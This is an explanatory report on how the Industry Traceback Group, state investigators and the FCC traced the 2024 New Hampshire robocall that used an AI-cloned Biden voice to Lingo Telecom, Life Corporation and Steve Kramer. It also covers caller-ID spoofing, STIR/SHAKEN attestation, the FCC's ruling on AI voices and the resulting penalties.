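# How the Industry Traceback Group traced the 2024 New Hampshire robocall that imitated President Biden

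## The fake Biden call and how phone calls are traced

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state got a recorded phone call in which a voice like President Joe Biden's told them not to vote. The voice was made by voice cloning, which uses AI to generate speech that sounds like a particular person, and the caller ID showed the number of someone who had nothing to do with the call. The Industry Traceback Group (ITG), which the phone industry runs to find the source of suspected illegal calls, traced sample calls back to a carrier, Lingo Telecom, and its customer, Life Corporation. Investigators then used subpoenas to trace the calls to Steve Kramer, the political consultant who had ordered them.

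### The call

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, included the full text of the message in its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), which proposed a fine against Lingo. The recording began by announcing Tuesday's primary and complaining that Republicans were pushing Democratic and nonpartisan voters to take part in theirs. It followed this with "What a bunch of malarkey", a stock phrase of Biden's. The voice then told listeners to save their vote for November, because voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans elect Donald Trump again: "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." This was false, since people who vote in a primary can still vote in the general election. The call ended with instructions for getting off the calling list, all in the imitation voice except the last sentence.

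New Hampshire Public Radio reported the next day, in *NH authorities investigating robocall that uses artificially created Biden voice* (2024), that the call began with the malarkey line. That line is the third sentence in the FCC's text, so the earliest reports may have relied on a recording that missed the start. The FCC put the number of calls at 9,581.

Biden was not on the Democratic ballot. He was skipping New Hampshire because its primary did not comply with party rules, Michigan Public (2024) reported, and his supporters in the state were asking people to write his name in. The treasurer of the political fundraising committee leading the write-in effort was a former chair of the state Democratic Party. The calls, which told Democrats to stay at home, displayed the treasurer's phone number, on a line in their spouse's name. The FCC found that neither of them had taken part in the calls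 or given anyone permission to use the number.

Spoofing means making caller ID show a number that is not the caller's. On 22 January, the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office's *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024) already described the call as apparently spoofed. Spoofing is possible because the caller's side fills in the number that travels with the call, and the network can deliver the call whether or not that number is correct, much as the post can deliver a letter with a false return address. A voter who called the number back would have reached the treasurer's household, and looking up the subscriber would have led an investigator to a victim of the spoofing rather than the caller.

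Spoofing does not change the call's route, though. A phone company accepted the call from a paying customer and passed it to another company, and so on until it reached the voter. Each company can look up who handed it the call, whatever number the caller ID showed.

### The Industry Traceback Group

USTelecom, a trade association of broadband and phone companies, leads the ITG. The group's executive director, Joshua Bercu, told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that USTelecom had led it for nearly ten years, which dates it to about 2015 (*Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu*). For its first few years it was a voluntary industry project. In December 2019, the TRACED Act, a federal law against illegal robocalls, required the FCC to register a single consortium to run private tracebacks. A traceback means finding a call's source by asking each phone company in its path which company or customer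 handed it the call. The consortium must be neutral and competent, follow written best practices, and limit its tracebacks to fraudulent, abusive or unlawful traffic.

The FCC's Enforcement Bureau picked the ITG in July 2020 and again in 2021 and 2022. The registration in force at the time of the Biden calls came from a contest with iconectiv, the company that administers the transfer of phone numbers between US carriers. The FCC settled that contest in *Implementing Section 13(d) of the Pallone-Thune Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement* (2023). Much of the argument was about neutrality, a fair concern when a trade association questions an industry that includes its own members. iconectiv accused USTelecom of siding with one segment of the industry. USTelecom answered that most of the ITG's executive committee were not USTelecom members, and that iconectiv's majority owner, Ericsson,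 had bought the internet phone company Vonage. The Bureau kept the ITG, largely because iconectiv had given too little detail about who would govern its traceback operation and how it would work.

The FCC must invite applications for the role of registered consortium every year, but the incumbent need not reapply and keeps the role until the FCC selects someone else. Nobody else applied in 2025, according to Fox's *Telephone and Texting Compliance*. The FCC invited applications again in *Enforcement Bureau Requests Letters of Intent to Become the Registered Industry Consortium* (2026), with a deadline of 25 May. Its *Order* (2026) of 27 August still named the ITG as the registered consortium.

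### One question per company

A traceback starts from a real example of a call, supplied with its date and time, the number that received it and the number shown on the caller ID. The Industry Traceback Group's *Policies and Procedures* (2022) allow examples from member companies, analytics firms that score calls for signs of fraud, enforcement agencies and organisations that scammers are impersonating. Bercu also mentions honeypots, which are phone lines set up to attract such calls.

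Staff check that the source is credible and that the call looks fraudulent, abusive or unlawful before they go further. They do this partly because US law restricts what phone companies may do with their customers' call records, and the ITG relies on an exception for protecting companies and users against fraud and abuse.

Staff then enter the call in an online portal, which notifies the company that delivered it. That company looks up the call and enters the name of the company it received the call from. The portal then notifies that company, which does the same. The trace has to go one step at a time because, as Bercu explained to Congress, each company knows only who sent it the call. Eventually the trace reaches the originating provider, the phone company that first put the call onto the public network. Since no other phone company sent it the call, it names its customer.

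In a hypothetical case, a woman in Nashua gets a scam recording at 6:42 on a Tuesday evening, and her phone shows a local dentist's number. She reports the call, and the ITG opens a trace.

1. Alder, her own phone company, finds the call in its records and answers that it came from Birch.
2. Birch, a wholesaler that carries calls between other companies, answers that it came from Cedar.
3. Cedar, another wholesaler, answers that it came from Dogwood.
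4. Dogwood finds that no phone company sent it the call. It came from a customer, a telemarketing firm called Elm Messaging.

Tracing the call required no information from the dentist. The false number even helped a little, because all four companies had logged it and could search for it.

Real traces are about this long. The Industry Traceback Group (2025) reports that its traces averaged 4.9 hops in 2024, down from 5.9 in 2023. The FCC's August 2026 order lists some individual requests, which give an idea of the pace. Traceback 17000 concerned a call at 16:15 UTC on 26 February 2024, about a month after the Biden calls, and the request reached a provider named Advantage Investors at 17:50 the next day. The request for traceback 17001 reached the same company five days after the call. Advantage Investors answered neither request.

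A trace can fail if one company doesn't respond, because the companies downstream of it don't know who passed it the call. It can also fail if a company responds too late. Phone companies keep call records for different lengths of time, and a provider that wants to shield a bad customer can stall until the records are gone. The FCC used to require most companies to respond "fully and in a timely manner", with a 24-hour limit only for gateway providers, the companies that bring foreign calls into the United States. In May 2023 it extended the limit to every provider in the path. The new rule took effect on 8 January 2024, 13 days before the Biden calls, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2023).

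The 24 hours can start only during business hours, so a request that arrives on a Friday evening counts as arriving at 8 a.m. on Monday. Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood could take four working days in total and all comply.

Many companies are faster than that. Bercu testified that traces that once took months now take hours or days, and that the ITG had conducted over 20,000 of them. These are the group's own figures, and the total is imprecise. USTelecom had put it at over 25,000 a few weeks earlier, in a letter to the FCC that Fox describes.

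A company that ignores traceback requests risks removal from the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, after which other providers must refuse its calls. Removal leaves a phone company almost unable to operate, but the process is slow. Keith (2026), in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*, reported that the FCC removed eight companies on 13 November 2026, including Advantage Investors, which had ignored requests more than two and a half years earlier.

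### Signed calls

There is a second source of information about where a call came from. Since 30 June 2021 the FCC has required phone companies, with some exceptions, to sign the calls on their internet-based networks under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The originating provider attaches a digitally signed statement of how far it vouches for the caller ID. The statement travels with the call through every company in between, and the company at the receiving end checks it against a certificate that identifies the signer. The FCC sets out three levels of attestation:

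- **A (full):** the provider put the call onto the network, knows the customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number shown.
- **B (partial):** the provider put the call onto the network and knows the customer, but has not verified any link to the number.
- **C (gateway):** the provider has no relationship with the caller, as when a call arrives from abroad.

If Dogwood signed the scam call, Alder can identify Dogwood from the signature without waiting for Birch and Cedar to answer their emails. The ITG collects signature data for this reason, and in 2024 it could identify a signing company in 70% of its traces.

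The Industry Traceback Group still has to ask every provider in a call's path, because the signature often doesn't identify the company that originated the call. The group told the FCC that the signer matched the originating provider in only 55% of cases. In 336 traces, the call carried an A-level signature from a company that had not originated it. Nine companies were recorded as A-level signers of calls but did not appear anywhere in the path that the trace found.

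A valid signature also does not guarantee that the caller ID is true. It shows who signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer has to check that the number belongs to the caller. If a company gives an A to every call a customer sends without checking, its signatures will be valid even when the numbers are false, as happened with Lingo's signatures on the New Hampshire calls.

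### What a trace can miss

The ITG traces only a sample of calls. It ran 3,606 traces of suspected illegal robocalls in 2024, while a single campaign can include millions of calls. If Elm Messaging spread its calls over three phone companies, tracing one call sent through Dogwood would not identify the other two. Tracing more calls reduces the chance of missing a company, but the size of a campaign has to come from the companies' own records.

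Every answer in a trace also depends on those records, and the ITG has to trust much of what providers tell it. A company can fail to respond, as 77 providers did at least three times each in 2024. It can also reply that it has no record of the call. The ITG reported a rise in such replies and regards them as an emerging tactic for blocking traces, though a company may be telling the truth. Some calls led to impostors that had registered web domains resembling those of real phone companies. In about 7% of completed traces, the provider said that someone had broken into its customer's system or account and used it to make the calls, which, if true, makes the customer a victim too.

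The ITG cannot punish anyone or compel an answer by itself. It can refer a company to the authorities, but under its Policies and Procedures it hands over detailed call records only in response to a subpoena or similar demand, or when someone's life or safety is in immediate danger. It received 330 subpoenas and similar demands in 2024, up from 198 in 2023.

Even when every company answers promptly and honestly, a trace ends at a phone company's customer. Here that customer is Elm Messaging, whose business is sending recordings. The person who wrote the script, chose the dentist's number and paid for the calls may be Elm's client, or a client of that client. The routing records of Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood do not contain that person's name. Elm has the name, but it is not a phone company and the 24-hour rule does not apply to it, so getting the name will take a subpoena if Elm won't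 share it voluntarily.

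## Tracing the calls to Lingo Telecom, Life Corporation and Steve Kramer

Investigators had Steve Kramer's name by 7 February 2024, 17 days after the calls, from Life Corporation's answer to a subpoena.

### From the complaint to Life

At about 6:17 on the evening of the calls, a man rang the treasurer of the Biden write-in committee about a political call he had just received from the treasurer's number. The treasurer thought little of it. By about eight o'clock, the treasurer had received ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers and rang one back. The woman who answered said that President Biden had called her and that she wanted to be taken off the list. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the final decision to fine Kramer, takes these details from the complaint the treasurer emailed to the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office at 9:11 the next morning, 22 January.

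The state knew from the complaint which false number the caller had used, but the ITG needed specific calls to trace. The New Hampshire Attorney General's Election Law Unit found some and sent them to the ITG, according to the office's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). YouMail and Nomorobo, two companies that block robocalls for their customers, helped identify the calls. Over 800 of the ITG's 5,014 US tracebacks in 2024 began with a law enforcement referral like this one, according to the Industry Traceback Group's *Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts of Suspected Unlawful Robocalls* (2025).

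The ITG issued at least ten traceback notices about the Biden calls, and all ten calls came from Life, according to a letter that a task force of state attorneys general sent to the company. The League of Women Voters' *First Amended Complaint* (2024) summarises the letter. The League filed that complaint in a lawsuit against Kramer and the companies involved, so its own claims about them are allegations.

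Ten calls are a small sample of a campaign of thousands, but they would probably have revealed any other customer who made a large share of the calls. If another customer had made a third of them, ten calls picked at random would all have missed that customer only about 2% of the time. A customer who made a twentieth of the calls would have been missed more often than not. These odds are only a rough guide because the investigators used whichever calls they could identify, not a random sample.

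The Attorney General's Office said Lingo was the originating provider for "many" of the calls, and Lingo named Life as its customer. At least one other phone company probably took calls from Life that night, because the FCC wrote that the calls went through Life to "originating providers", in the plural. The FCC did not name the others. According to the League's summary of a later FCC letter, Lingo did not dispute in its replies to the ITG that the calls were illegal.

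The ITG's response to the FCC's subpoena is dated 31 January, nine days after the treasurer's complaint. The trace to Life must have been complete by then, and may have been complete several days earlier. The group's report on its work in 2024 contains only annual totals, and Bercu did not mention the case in his testimony to Congress, so neither source gives the number of companies in each path or how many hours they took to reply.

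### Lingo's earlier tracebacks

The ITG already knew Lingo, which had received at least 517 traceback notices by August 2022, according to the League of Women Voters. The notices concerned suspected scams, such as callers posing as the Social Security Administration or Amazon. That month, the state task force demanded information from the company, which was formerly Matrix Telecom and trades under several names. The Federal Trade Commission also told it to stop routing illegal robocalls, citing 49 calls that the ITG had traced.

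The Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force wrote to Lingo again on 3 November 2023, less than three months before the Biden calls. In its *State AG Task Force NOTICE Letter to LINGO* (2023), the task force told Lingo that the company did not appear to have done enough to find and stop suspected illegal traffic. It counted another 173 traceback notices, by the League's account, and listed 439 suspicious calls that Lingo had carried, about a third of them with A-level attestations.

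These totals call for some caution because they include traces in which Lingo was only an intermediate carrier, and a carrier that handles a lot of traffic will receive more notices than a small one. But Lingo kept receiving notices after the New Hampshire case. In its *State AG Task Force 2nd NOTICE Letter to Lingo Apr 2025* (2025), the task force counted more than 105 notices since its letter of November 2023.

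Accounts of the case disagree about where Lingo is based. The Attorney General's Office called it Texas-based, and so did the FCC in a news release reprinted as Telecompetitor's *FCC Demands Entity Behind N.H. Robocalls Stop Illegal Effort* (2024). *NH attorney general, FCC trace AI robocalls impersonating Biden back to Texas* (Rogers, 2024) also placed it in Texas. In February, *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (Flick, Craig and Sandler, 2024) called it a Michigan company. When the FCC proposed its fine in May, it put Lingo's headquarters in Southfield, Michigan, and listed Dallas among the company's other locations. Life Corporation is based in Arlington, Texas.

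### The orders and letters of 6 February

On Tuesday 6 February, New Hampshire's attorney general, John Formella, held a press conference in Concord and named Life and its owner, Walter Monk, as the source of the calls. State and federal authorities took four formal steps that day, two against Life and two against Lingo.

New Hampshire ordered Life to stop violating the state's election laws, in particular the law against knowingly using deception to deter people from voting. The Election Law Unit also sent subpoenas and document preservation notices to Life, Lingo and others that might hold records.

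The task force sent Life the letter about the ten traces, warning that the company might have broken the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts calls using an artificial or prerecorded voice, as well as the Truth in Caller ID Act and federal telemarketing rules. According to the League of Women Voters, the task force also wrote that Lingo had been wrong to vouch for Life's right to use the number. It added that some of the calls fitted the pattern of a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a phone line with calls so that nobody else can use it.

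The FCC's letter to Lingo, a *Notice of Suspected Illegal Robocall Traffic*, gave the company 14 days to investigate the calls and report the results. It also required Lingo to block the calls and any similar traffic unless it could explain why they were legal. TLP's *FCC Releases Public Notice on Robocall-Related Permissible Blocking of Lingo Telecom* (2024) describes these terms and those of a public notice that the FCC addressed to every US phone company on the same day. Under the public notice, other companies could refuse Lingo's calls if Lingo failed to deal with its illegal traffic within 48 hours, or if it failed to take effective measures within 14 days to stop new and renewing customers from making illegal calls. A company that decided to block Lingo had to tell the FCC and give its reasons.

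The notice conditionally permitted other providers to block Lingo's traffic and protected them from legal liability if they did. The FCC would have had to issue a further order to require them to block it. In its news release, the FCC made the notice sound tougher than it was, saying that it "strongly encourages" other providers not to carry suspicious traffic from Lingo.

By then, Lingo had already suspended Life's service after learning that the calls were under investigation, according to the Attorney General's Office. The suspension did not affect the Biden calls, the last of which had gone out at 7:12 p.m. on 21 January. Callers received a warning or lost their service in 69% of the tracebacks that the ITG completed in 2024.

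Formella would not discuss a motive. His office was still investigating whether Life had worked for anyone else and said it could not comment on that. Life gave its own answer the next day.

### Life's answer to the subpoena

The FCC's order against Kramer cites Life's subpoena response, dated 7 February, throughout. Life stated that Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership and control, had used its services and equipment to make the calls. It named Kramer as the client who had requested them, and it produced the emails in which he ordered them.

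The full chain therefore ran from Kramer to Voice Broadcasting, then to Life, and then to Lingo, which put its share of the calls on the public network. Voice Broadcasting leases calling software and equipment to political campaigns and other clients, and Life supplies the phone service these systems need. The League of Women Voters gives the same Arlington address for both companies. It also cites a lease that Kramer signed with Voice Broadcasting in April 2010, after which he used the company for hundreds of projects. Voice Broadcasting knew Kramer well, but a traceback could not reach that company.

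The public first heard Kramer's name 16 days later, on 23 February, when NBC News published the story of Paul Carpenter, a magician who said that Kramer had paid him to make the recording. The investigators already had Kramer's name and emails before Carpenter spoke publicly. Kramer accepted responsibility on 26 February. He said that day that the FCC had already subpoenaed him, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2024).

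The trace seems to have helped bring Carpenter forward. According to the League, he contacted an NBC reporter when he learned of the state's criminal investigation. Formella had announced that investigation on 6 February, relying on the tracebacks. Kramer had planned to keep quiet until after South Carolina's primary in late February.

### How Kramer ordered the calls

Kramer claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states. The League alleges that he had already tried the technique in September 2023, when he sent 300 likely Republican primary voters in South Carolina a call that used AI to imitate Senator Lindsey Graham's voice and asked whom they supported.

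Emails that the FCC obtained show that the New Hampshire calls took little work. On Friday 19 January, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting for a robocall of about 25,000 calls on Sunday night. At 8:57 on Saturday morning, he sent Carpenter a script. He later said that he had written it himself and included "malarkey" because people know it as Biden's word. Carpenter ran the script through voice-synthesis software from ElevenLabs and returned two versions of the recording at 10:13. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150 through Venmo.

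That Saturday Kramer also sent Voice Broadcasting a list of people to call, in a file whose title referred to Democratic voters in the February 2020 presidential primary. The recording followed about half an hour later. Kramer wanted the calls to start at 6:15 p.m. on Sunday and expected them to finish by 8:45.

On Sunday Kramer supplied the caller ID number, which he had found in the write-in committee's filings with the Federal Election Commission. He told investigators that he wanted a New Hampshire number because people in the state would be more likely to pick up. Voice Broadcasting suggested adding a closing sentence telling people to call the same number if they wanted no more calls, and Kramer agreed. That addition is why the last sentence of the message was not in Biden's voice, and it also gave people a reason to call the treasurer.

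In *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, Balasubramaniyan (2024) reported on 25 January that his company's analysis of the audio, which did not rely on phone records, pointed to ElevenLabs' software. The Attorney General's Office could not confirm this on 6 February, but Carpenter later said he had used ElevenLabs. Such an analysis can suggest which program made a voice, but investigators need other evidence to find the person who used it.

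At 10:28 on Monday morning, a little over an hour after the treasurer's complaint, Kramer texted Carpenter a link to a news story about the calls with the message "Shhhhhhh". According to Carpenter's declaration in the voters' lawsuit, Kramer later told him by phone that the call could not be traced because it was spoofed. Carpenter had his own reasons to distance himself from Kramer, but he also said that Kramer had asked him to delete their emails, which is at least consistent with Kramer hoping to stay hidden.

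If Kramer did believe it, he was wrong, because Lingo still knew the calls had come from Life. Deleting Carpenter's copies of the emails would not have helped much either, because Life was able to produce the ones Kramer had sent to Voice Broadcasting.

### How many calls there were

Several counts of the calls are in circulation, and they do not reconcile.

| Count | What it measures | Where it comes from |
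|---|---|---|
| About 5,000 | People Kramer said he had sent the call to | His interview with investigators, 29 February |
| 5,000 to 25,000 | Calls made | Nomorobo's estimate, published 6 February |
| 9,581 | Calls that Voice Broadcasting started on Life's equipment, showing the false number | Life's subpoena response, 7 February |
| 3,978 | Calls from Life that Lingo carried on 21 January | Lingo's call records, 27 March |
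| 13,235 | Calls from Life, showing the false number, that Lingo signed with an A-level attestation | Lingo's late disclosure, 15 May |
| Roughly 20,000 | People the calls reached | Rogers, 6 February, with no source given |

Lingo's first count is consistent with Life's. If Life made 9,581 calls and Lingo carried 3,978 of them, other phone companies carried the remaining 5,603, which would fit the FCC's mention of several originating providers.

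Lingo's second count is about 3,700 higher than Life's total for the whole campaign, although Lingo was supposed to have carried only part of it. Lingo disclosed the figure shortly before the FCC released its proposed fine, and the agency left it out of the calculation because it had not had time to check it. The two companies may have counted calls differently. A phone system can log several attempts to reach one number, and one company might count every attempt while the other counts only the last. That is a guess, and it would not explain why Lingo's own two figures are so far apart.

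In one paragraph of its proposed fine against Lingo, the FCC credits the ITG with identifying Lingo as the originator of 3,978 calls. Elsewhere in the document, the FCC takes that number from Lingo's own records, which Lingo handed over eight weeks after the ITG had answered its subpoena. The task force's letter to Life cited only ten traceback notices, so the 3,978 figure almost certainly came from Lingo. The League's complaint gives another figure, 9,851, which looks like 9,581 with two digits swapped.

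The best available figure for the size of the campaign is 9,581 calls. It comes from Life, the company whose equipment made the calls, and the pace is plausible. If the calls began at 6:15, as Kramer had asked, reaching that number by 7:12 would have taken about 168 calls a minute, almost exactly the rate needed to make 25,000 by 8:45. The figure is less reliable because Life was under investigation when it supplied it. The FCC based its fines on smaller sets of calls that its staff had verified, 2,000 in Lingo's case and 3,000 in Kramer's.

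## The FCC's ruling on AI voices and its two penalties

On 8 February 2024, two days after New Hampshire named Life as the source of the calls, the FCC released a ruling that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) covers robocalls in AI-generated voices. Later that year it fined Kramer $6 million and settled with Lingo for $1 million. Both penalties concerned the false caller ID and relied on other rules, so the FCC could have imposed them without the ruling.

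### The ruling

The TCPA has restricted robocalls since 1991. Anyone who calls a mobile phone or a home line with "an artificial or prerecorded voice" needs the consent of the person called, except in emergencies or where the FCC has made an exemption. Congress did not define either kind of voice, so it was open to dispute whether the law covered speech generated by AI. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) settled the question. It is a declaratory ruling, which explains how an existing law applies and creates no new offence.

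The FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words, and that a call uses a prerecorded voice if AI plays recorded messages. It also relied on its 2020 ruling about soundboards, systems that let a live agent choose which recorded clips to play. The FCC had decided in that ruling that the agent's involvement did not exempt a call from the law, and it applied the same logic to AI that talks with people as an agent would.

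Kramer's message was a recording, so it would have counted as a prerecorded voice even if a human impressionist had made it. The ruling matters more for AI systems that hold a conversation, since a company using one might otherwise have claimed that the system was equivalent to a live caller.

Callers need written consent if the message contains advertising or telemarketing. Every message must also begin by identifying whoever is responsible for it, which Kramer's did not do. According to the FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules*, a campaign needs consent to robocall a mobile phone but can robocall a home landline up to three times in 30 days without it. A campaign can therefore still use a cloned voice on landlines if it says who is calling and breaks no other law.

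FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel said the ruling let state attorneys general pursue the people behind robocalls that use AI voices and seek damages. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks made the narrower claim that it gave the attorneys general certainty about their authority.

### Whether the trace led to the ruling

The ruling came soon after the FCC's letter to Lingo, as the law firm Cooley noted in *FCC: AI-Generated Robocalls Illegal Under the TCPA* (2024), but the FCC was considering AI voices before the trace began. It had opened its inquiry into AI and robocalls on 16 November 2023, two months before the calls, and had already written that voice cloning appeared to fall under the TCPA. On 16 January, five days before the calls, 26 state attorneys general urged it to treat any AI-generated human voice as artificial.

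USTelecom, which leads the ITG, also contributed to the ruling by filing comments that asked the FCC to confirm that the law covered AI-generated voices. None of the comments the FCC received opposed that reading. Bercu welcomed the ruling in USTelecom's *Statement on FCC AI Robocalls Ruling*.

The calls probably sped up the ruling. Rosenworcel announced her proposal about a week before the ruling came out. In *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024), another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, interpreted her proposal as a response to both the calls and the attorneys general. The public did not hear about the trace until 6 February, days after her announcement and four days after the commissioners adopted the ruling.

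The ITG's response to the FCC's subpoena is dated 31 January, so the commissioners may have known more than the public about Lingo and Life when they adopted the ruling on 2 February, but their reasoning didn't depend on either company. The ruling mentions the New Hampshire calls only in a footnote, which cites a news story as an example of harmful voice cloning.

In her May and September 2024 statements on the penalties, Rosenworcel said that the FCC had issued the ruling and "then" worked with carriers to trace the calls. She had the order wrong, because the ITG had responded two days before the FCC adopted the ruling. Her version would also mean that the trace could not have prompted the ruling.

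### Later proposals on AI calls

The ruling did not require callers to disclose that a voice was AI-generated. The FCC (2024) published a proposal to require this that September, along with a definition of AI-generated calls. Rosenworcel said callers would have to disclose an AI voice at the start of the call. The FCC does not appear to have adopted or withdrawn the proposal. Its draft order for September 2026, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), would change several TCPA rules, mostly on how people withdraw their consent, but its summary lists no rule on disclosing AI voices.

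On 31 August 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, asked the FCC to let political organisations use artificial or prerecorded voices in calls to mobile phones without consent (Swenson, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026). It argued that the current rules restrict free speech and that the change would help groups reach more voters, including in other languages. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology replied that a waiver so close to an election would invite abuse. Some laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still have applied. An FCC spokesperson said on 20 October that the agency had no plans to issue an order on the request, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

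### Kramer's $6 million fine

The FCC proposed Kramer's fine in May 2024 and made it final in a forfeiture order released on 30 September. It fined him under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids knowingly causing caller ID to show misleading or inaccurate information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC found two of these three intentions, though the Act requires only one.

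The TCPA was another possible basis for a fine. In 2023, the FCC used it to fine John Burkman and Jacob Wohl $5,134,000 for robocalls meant to suppress votes in 2020. The evidence against Kramer fit the spoofing law well because he had told investigators how and why he picked the number.

The first parts of the case were simple. Kramer had looked up the treasurer's number himself, so he knew the caller ID was inaccurate. It was also misleading, since it suggested the call came from New Hampshire and from a known supporter of Biden's write-in campaign.

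To show intent to defraud, the FCC used four of the five common-law elements of fraud: the statement was false, it concerned something important, the speaker knew it was false, and the speaker meant to deceive. It left out the fifth, that somebody acted on the falsehood, because the Act requires only the intent, so the FCC didn't have to find a voter who had stayed at home. It identified three false statements: that Biden had recorded the message, that people needed to save their vote for November, and that calling the treasurer's number would get them off the list.

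The FCC also found that Kramer meant to harm voters and the treasurer. He expected people to call the number back, and told investigators he chose it because he knew the treasurer "would blow it up".

Kramer said publicly that he had wanted to show why AI needed regulation, and compared himself to someone who gets through airport security to expose its flaws. That might explain why he wanted to deceive people, but it doesn't mean he had no intention of deceiving them, since the demonstration worked only if voters believed the call. He did not make this argument to the FCC in a formal reply, and only confirmed by email that he had received the proposed fine, without responding to its substance. Commissioner Nathan Simington dissented from the final order without a written statement.

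The FCC started from $1,000 per call, as it had in earlier spoofing cases, and doubled it because the conduct was intentional, egregious and harmful. Staff had checked 3,000 of the 9,581 calls and confirmed that each displayed the treasurer's number, so the sum was:

$1,000 × 2 × 3,000 = $6,000,000.

At the same rate, Kramer's fine for all 9,581 calls would have been about $19 million. The legal maximum was $14,067 per call, or roughly $135 million for the whole campaign. The FCC said that checking every call can take a lot of time and that fining people for a sample of calls is enough to punish and deter them.

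### The form behind Lingo's signatures

In May 2024, the FCC proposed fining Lingo for failing to fully implement STIR/SHAKEN. The FCC alleged that Lingo had given Life's calls A-level attestations although Life had no link to the treasurer's number.

Lingo gave two explanations. On 20 February it told the FCC that its switch, the equipment that routes calls, had "inadvertently" signed Life's calls with an A. On 27 March it said it had verified the number through its contract with Life, under a policy of giving A-level attestations to customers who certified their own numbers. The FCC wrote that it could not tell which explanation was right and that Lingo had apparently broken the rule either way.

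Lingo based the policy on a one-page form it had written, dated 2 July 2021, two days after the STIR/SHAKEN deadline. Life ticked a box to certify that it would identify its customers and had a verified association with the numbers they used, including numbers that Lingo had not supplied. Lingo then gave all of Life's calls an A-level attestation.

No fixed penalty existed for a wrong attestation. The FCC borrowed the $1,000 per call from its spoofing cases, reasoning that a false A makes spoofing more harmful because other companies use the ratings to decide which calls to block or label. It made no adjustment up or down and applied the figure to the calls its staff had verified:

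$1,000 × 2,000 = $2,000,000.

Brendan Carr, then a commissioner, agreed to propose the fine but worried about "rulemaking through enforcement", in which an agency creates a new duty by punishing a company for breaching it. He pointed out that Lingo had taken steps to implement STIR/SHAKEN and that the dispute was over whether it had chosen the right rating.

Simington (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington*, went further and said Lingo had probably met the industry's standards, which the FCC had adopted instead of writing its own. He asked what a new form should contain if one like Life's was inadequate, and whether a company that didn't replace its forms immediately would face a penalty of $1,000 a call. He too voted for the proposal, but said the FCC must now set clear rules.

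The wording of the technical standard partly supports Simington. It allows an A if the provider "has ascertained that the customer is authorized to use a number", and lists a business agreement as one way to do that. Lingo had an agreement of sorts, but the FCC replied that a blanket form that leaves all the checking to the customer verifies nothing. The body that oversees STIR/SHAKEN also classifies any A on an illegally spoofed call as improper.

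The FCC had the better argument in this case. Life ticked the box two and a half years before Kramer chose the treasurer's number, and the form gave Lingo no evidence about that number or any other. Simington's complaint about unclear rules is still fair, because a company reading the standard in 2021 could not have known how much checking the FCC would later expect.

The FCC's claim that proper checks would likely have exposed the hoax is less convincing, because Lingo could have given the calls a B-level attestation, which requires no verified link to the number, and still transmitted them. Some recipients' phone companies might then have blocked the calls or marked them as suspicious, but the FCC did not estimate how many.

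In April 2026, nearly two years after Simington had asked for clear rules, the FCC proposed that originating providers check their customers more strictly. Carr, by then chairman, addressed the subject again in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026), writing that some of these providers were not doing enough to vet their customers.

### What the FCC learned from the trace

The trace gave the FCC the names of two companies, and most of the evidence for the fines came later.

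| Fact | How the FCC learned it |
|---|---|
| Lingo put some of the calls on the network, and Life was its customer | The trace, in the ITG's subpoena response of 31 January |
| Kramer ordered the calls through Voice Broadcasting, which made 9,581 of them | Life's subpoena response, 7 February |
| Kramer chose the treasurer's number deliberately | His interview with investigators, 29 February |
| Carpenter made the recording from Kramer's script | Subpoena responses from both men, 20 March |
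| Lingo gave 3,978 of the calls an A | Lingo's subpoena response, 27 March |
| Lingo relied on the 2021 form | Lingo's subpoena response, 27 March |

The trace may have contributed more to the case against Lingo than the table shows. The ITG collects signature data, and the state task force complained on 6 February that Lingo had vouched for the number. Investigators therefore probably knew about the A-level attestations before Lingo admitted to them, but they still needed Lingo's documents to find out why it had given those attestations.

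The FCC appears not to have fined Life or Voice Broadcasting. Rosenworcel said in May 2024 that the actions against Kramer and Lingo would "tie up" the investigation. She did not explain why neither company was included, but a spoofing case against either would have required proof of intent, and Kramer said the company he used to send the calls knew nothing of his plan.

### Lingo's settlement

Lingo settled on 21 August 2024 for half the proposed fine. The FCC's consent decree, *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), required a first payment of $100,000 within 30 days and three more of $300,000 each over the following year.

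Lingo admitted the facts about its policy and the form, but not that it had broken the rule. The decree omits Lingo's earlier account of the switch but adds two other reasons Lingo had for trusting Life: its past research on the company and 16 years of experience with Life's calls. Because the decree ended the case, the FCC never made a final decision on the objections from Carr and Simington.

Under the compliance plan, Lingo can give an A only when it supplied the caller's number itself. This rule is stricter than the industry standard and would have ruled out an A for the Biden calls, because the treasurer's number came from another phone company. Lingo must also collect documents proving the identity of customers who buy the type of internet phone connection that Life used, and confirm that no court or agency has found that they broke robocall laws. It can't accept payment in cash, gift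 cards or cryptocurrency for carrying calls.

One condition is that before Lingo carries calls for another phone company, it must get confirmation from the ITG that the company has answered all its traceback requests on time for the past 12 months. The reporting and training requirements last 36 months, until August 2027, and the FCC can add a year for each breach.

### Lingo's traceback record since 2019

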